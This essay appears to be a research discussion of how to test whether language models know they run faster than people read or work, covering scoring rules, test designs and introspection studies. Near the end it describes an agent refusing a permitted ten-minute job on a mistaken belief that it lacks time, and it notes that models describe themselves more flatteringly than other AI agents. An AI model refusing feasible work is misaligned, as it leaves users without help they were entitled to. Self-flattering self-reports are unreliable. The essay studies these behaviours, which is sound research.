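1. The right answer is very different for a model and for a person.
2. The model gives the answer that would be right for a person.
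3. A model that understood the difference would not give that answer.

The first premise is clearly true of the book, which takes a person about 35 hours to read and a model on a commercial service 8 to 20 seconds. It isn't true of tasks that take a person and a model about the same time, and for those you can't tell from the answer whose time the model gave.

Checking the second premise requires knowing how long the task takes the model and how long it takes a person. Most of the forecasts that researchers have measured are wrong, but they are not clearly the times a person would need. For example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave much shorter times for themselves than for a professional. The premise fits much better when a model forecasts several working weeks for a job that takes an agent minutes.

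The third premise is the hardest to defend, because it treats a bad performance as proof of missing knowledge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers are usually careful about the opposite mistake, since they know that a student can pass a test by cheating. But when a language model fails, they rarely consider that it may be like a student who knows the material and fails from anxiety. People often underestimate how long their own work will take, but this doesn't mean they don't know they are human.

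A model can also have information that it doesn't use. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports that a model may fail a direct question about a grammatical rule even though the probabilities it assigns to sentences reflect that rule. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information a model contains from the information that shapes its judgments about itself. A model might correctly answer that AI reads faster than people, then say it would need 40 hours to read a particular novel. The second answer would be a real failure to apply that fact, but it wouldn't show that the model didn't know it.

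How much a wrong answer counts therefore depends on how often a model that understood the difference would give it anyway. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{does not understand})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{understands})}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to understand or not understand how it differs from a person, and it is asked how long "you, the AI" would take to read a book. If 80% of models that don't understand the difference would say "40 hours", but only 2% of those that do, that answer raises the probability that the model doesn't understand from 50% to 98%. If the question is "How long does this book take to read?", both kinds of model might say "40 hours" 90% of the time, and the probability stays at 50%. A coding forecast that is three times too long might come from 60% of models that don't understand and 40%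 of those that do, which raises the probability only to 60%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much the wording of the question and the size of the error matter.

### Other explanations for a wrong answer

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes several ways a model's prediction about itself can go wrong, and a lack of self-knowledge is only one of them. The researcher may ask the wrong question, or the model may misinterpret it. The model may lack the information, or have it but report it inaccurately. The researcher may then misread the reply or measure the behavior badly. Asking the question may also change the behavior.

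For time estimates, five explanations are worth separating.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| It took "you" to mean the user's team | The estimate falls sharply when the question says that the AI will do the work |
| It knows it is fast but not how fast | The estimate becomes about right when the prompt states its speed |
| It misjudged the task | The steps it lists differ from the steps the task needs |
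| It misjudged how long it would go on working | It lists the right steps but stops much earlier or later than it predicted |
| It answered as a human by default | Its estimates for itself match human times, even on tasks where people are faster |

Asking for a token count as well as a time would help separate several of these explanations. Suppose an agent forecasts 30 minutes for a job that takes it 10 minutes, during which it generates 48,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second. A researcher could tell the agent its speed and ask again. If the new forecast is about 10 minutes, the agent was only missing its speed. If the forecast is still 30 minutes and the agent expects to write 144,000 tokens, it has overestimated the work. If it correctly expects 48,000 tokens but still says 30 minutes, it can't have calculated the time from the tokens and the speed, and is more likely to be giving a habitual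 answer.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list the main part of this test, telling agents their speed, as future work. The existing evidence on tokens counts slightly against the idea that overestimating the work is the general cause, since the agents that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated how many tokens they would use. However, those were different agents on different tasks.

When an agent forecasts the wrong time for a task, it can be hard to tell whether it misjudged the task or how long it would keep working. An agent like GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually stopped after about half an hour on ProgramBench, could understand a program perfectly and still forecast the wrong time. Replacing "complete this task" with a fixed stopping point, such as passing 50 particular tests, would give the agent much less freedom over when to stop. If its forecasts then became accurate, the earlier errors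 came from misjudging how long it would keep working.

Tasks that people do faster than agents can show whether an agent is defaulting to human times or tends to give long estimates in general. On a coding job that the agent finishes faster than a person would, both lead to an overestimate. But if a desktop job takes a person two minutes and an agent six, an agent that defaults to the human time will estimate two minutes, which is too short, while one that pads every estimate will estimate more than six.

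With enough tasks, a researcher could fit

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta_m \log T_m + \beta_h \log T_h + \varepsilon$$

where $T_m$ is the model's actual time and $T_h$ the person's. If the estimates follow human durations, $\beta_h$ will be near 1 and $\beta_m$ near 0. This works only if some tasks are long for people and short for agents, or the reverse. The weak link that Bai and colleagues found between human time and agents' token use suggests that such tasks are common enough.

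### Right answers can be misleading too

A model that answers "in seconds" may be repeating a phrase it learned about AI. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model can produce it from its training, without examining itself.

Asking a model about tasks that are slow for models would show whether "in seconds" is just a learned phrase. Writing a 100,000-word novel takes about 133,000 tokens, or 28 minutes at 80 tokens a second, not counting reasoning. An agent needs at least 20 minutes to run a 20-minute test suite. A model that also answers "in seconds" for these tasks doesn't deserve much credit for its answer about the book.

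A model that always gives the same guess can be right by luck. If a model says "ten seconds" for a 500,000-word book, the researcher should also ask about a 5,000-word story, which should take about a second.

A model might answer correctly by using what it knows about AI systems in general rather than about itself. Running it at a different speed would reveal this, because its answer wouldn't change. But a correct answer based on general knowledge still shows that the model can distinguish its own reading time from a person's.

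### Scoring three replies about a book

Suppose a user asks, "How long would it take you, the AI, to read a 500,000-word book?" One model answers "about 40 hours" and another "instantly". A third replies, "It would take between 5 seconds and 2 minutes on a commercial service, if the book fits in my context window, and perhaps 10 minutes to 2 hours on a home computer."

A scoring rule has to reward the third reply for being right without encouraging models to give ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. Lin and colleagues faced this problem with budgets. Their prompt asked for a range as narrow as possible that still covered the true value. One way to turn that into a score, where lower is better, is

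$$S = \log_{10}\frac{u}{l} + 10m$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range, and $m$ is how far the true time lies outside it, in factors of ten. A single number counts as a range of zero width. The 10 sets how cautious a model should be. Widening the range a little always costs that little, but saves ten times as much whenever the true time lies beyond that end. The best range therefore leaves a 10% chance of a miss on each side.

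The table scores the replies for a commercial service that takes 13 seconds and a home computer that takes 15 minutes. It treats "instantly" as one second and adds a fourth reply that covers almost every possibility.

| Reply | Commercial service | Home computer |
|---|---|---|
| "About 40 hours" | 40 | 22 |
| "Instantly" | 11 | 30 |
| Range for each kind of service | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| "Between a second and 40 hours" | 5.2 | 5.2 |

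On the home computer, "instantly" scores worse than "about 40 hours", although only "about 40 hours" looks like an answer for a person. The reply that covers everything scores better than both, although it doesn't distinguish a model from a person. The size of the error therefore can't be the only score. A second score should record whether the reply separates the model's time from a person's.

An answer of "about 40 hours" gets the scale wrong and doesn't distinguish the model from a person. It is about 11,000 times too long for the commercial service but within 15% of the 35 hours a person would need, so it counts as a human-default answer. "Instantly" distinguishes the model from a person but gives little indication of scale, so it deserves partial credit and a follow-up request for a number.

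The third reply passes both tests, because its ranges contain the true times and end far below 35 hours. It also deserves credit for its assumptions, because they change the estimate. An answer of "It depends on the hardware" with no figure should get no credit.

### What would a sound test look like?

The most useful questions come in pairs. In separate sessions, the researcher asks how long a task would take the model and how long it would take a person, then compares the ratio of the two estimates with the ratio of the actual times. Any error that multiplies both estimates by the same factor cancels out. This example uses the actual ratios for the book, the desktop job, and a coding job that takes a person 90 minutes and an agent 10.

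| Person's time divided by model's time | Book | Coding job | Desktop job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 9,700 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Model that answers as a person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model that always claims to be 100 times faster | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model that doubles every duration | 9,700 | 9 | 0.33 |

The last model gets every duration wrong by a factor of two but gets the ratio between its own time and a person's exactly right. The model that always answers that it is 100 times faster would appear accurate if the test included only long documents. The test therefore also needs tasks where people are faster, such as the desktop job, where that answer is wrong.

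The researcher also has to account for the model not knowing its own reading speed. One version of the prompt could state that the book has 670,000 tokens and that the service reads 50,000 tokens a second. Dividing gives about 13 seconds, so if the model still answers 40 hours, missing data can't be the reason. But these details also remind the model that it is an AI, so the test needs a version without them. For that version, the researcher could accept any answer within a factor of ten, which for a commercial service means roughly one second to three minutes.

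The wording of the question should vary too. If a model gives an estimate in seconds only when the question mentions AI, it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it without a reminder.

Finally, the test should include decisions that depend on the estimate. A user might write, "My train leaves in ten minutes. Can you read this novel and tell me how it ends before I go?" A model that assumes it reads at human speed would probably say no. Some models may say yes to almost anything, so half of the decisions should involve work that won't finish in time, such as a 20-minute test suite. A model that always says yes would then get only half right.

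If a model gives an estimate of 40 hours for the book but agrees to finish it before the train leaves, the stated estimate isn't guiding its decision. It would matter more in practice if a model correctly estimated "seconds" but refused the job for lack of time, because the correct estimate would not have prevented the mistaken refusal.

With 20 tasks, two workers, three wordings, prompts with and without speeds, and ten repeats, the estimates would take 2,400 short sessions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used 4,100 for their wording experiment, so this is feasible. Measuring how long people take would probably be the expensive part.

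### Does a model need introspection to answer?

A model could know a lot about language models in general without special access to its own processing. Researchers who study introspection try to separate this general knowledge from such access. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from training data. By this definition, a model that reports its own name is probably not introspecting, because the name is likely to be in its training data or its prompt.

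To test for introspection, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character, and then trained another model on the same information about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that each model had information about itself that the other lacked.

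The same method failed when the models had to predict the length of their responses, which a forecast of generation time depends on. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a short reply by internally working out what it would say, but can't do this for a long one. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result shows that a model can predict some features of its own replies without being able to usefully predict their length.

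#### Later studies disagree

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that when a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does, the reason may be differences between the two models rather than introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The other model's predictions were as accurate as the model's predictions about itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior more than other models' explanations did.

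*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could identify their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Like serving speed, temperature is set outside the model. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on another model's. Speed should be even harder to detect, because temperature at least affects the text, whereas a fast service and a slow one can produce the same text.

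Lindsey found more direct evidence of introspection by changing models' internal states. In one case, he inserted a pattern associated with text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an unusual thought related to loudness before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern. The best models detected and named inserted concepts about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings.

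Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it depends on the internal state it describes. Even perfect access to its internal states wouldn't be enough for a model to work out its speed. If a provider moved the model to chips that were twice as fast, the model would do essentially the same calculations and give the same estimate, even though it was running faster.

#### Knowledge of AI in general

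Introspection might still help a model predict how thorough it will be or when it will stop. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know tendencies like these in themselves, though they didn't test runtime. They measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict how these rates would vary between situations.

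| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better results than asking it about AI agents in general, and larger models were not clearly better. Training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of single replies from 45.8% to 73.6%, but barely changed its predictions about its general tendencies. A natural runtime depends on such tendencies, so a model could predict its next few words well and still be unable to predict how long it usually works.

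This is consistent with Fable 5 and Sol giving similar estimates for "you" and "a frontier AI agent". Blandfort and Pawar also found that models described themselves more favorably than they described AI agents in general. But a bias toward flattering answers would make forecasts shorter, so it can't explain why they are too long.

A model can rule out 40 hours for the book question using only the general knowledge that language models process text far faster than people read.

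### How much can missing data excuse?

Garikaparthi argues that models have no information about their own speed. If so, tests of time estimates may mostly measure whether anyone has told the models how fast they are. A wrong answer wouldn't necessarily show that a model is confused about what it is, just as most people know they are human but can't say how fast signals travel along their nerves.

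A consistent overestimate fits this explanation, since a model that always assumes too low a speed will overestimate the duration every time. GPT-5's better forecasts after feedback also fit it, although the tasks had changed too.

But missing data can only explain errors about as large as the uncertainty it creates. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol at speeds that differ by up to a factor of 14, so a model that doesn't know which service it is on could easily misjudge its writing time by a factor of three or six. Even a weak home computer might need only about an hour for the book, so not knowing the hardware can't explain an estimate of 40 hours.

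These tests require a model to apply a fact about itself, and a researcher can check the answers with a clock, which is impossible for most of what models write about themselves. If an agent turns down a ten-minute job because it would take too long, it makes little difference to the user whether the agent lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it.

A wrong answer can show that a model doesn't know how it differs from a person only if the question was clear and the error was very large. Most of the published evidence meets only one of these conditions. The plans with time estimates hundreds of times too long don't specify who will do the work. The direct questions that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked produced average overestimates small enough that missing data could explain them. GPT-5's forecast for building a test suite was much further off, but that was one run of an older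 model. ChatGPT's promise to edit a manuscript in 48 hours comes closer to meeting both conditions, since it was about its own work and far too long, but the evidence for it is a single complaint on a forum.
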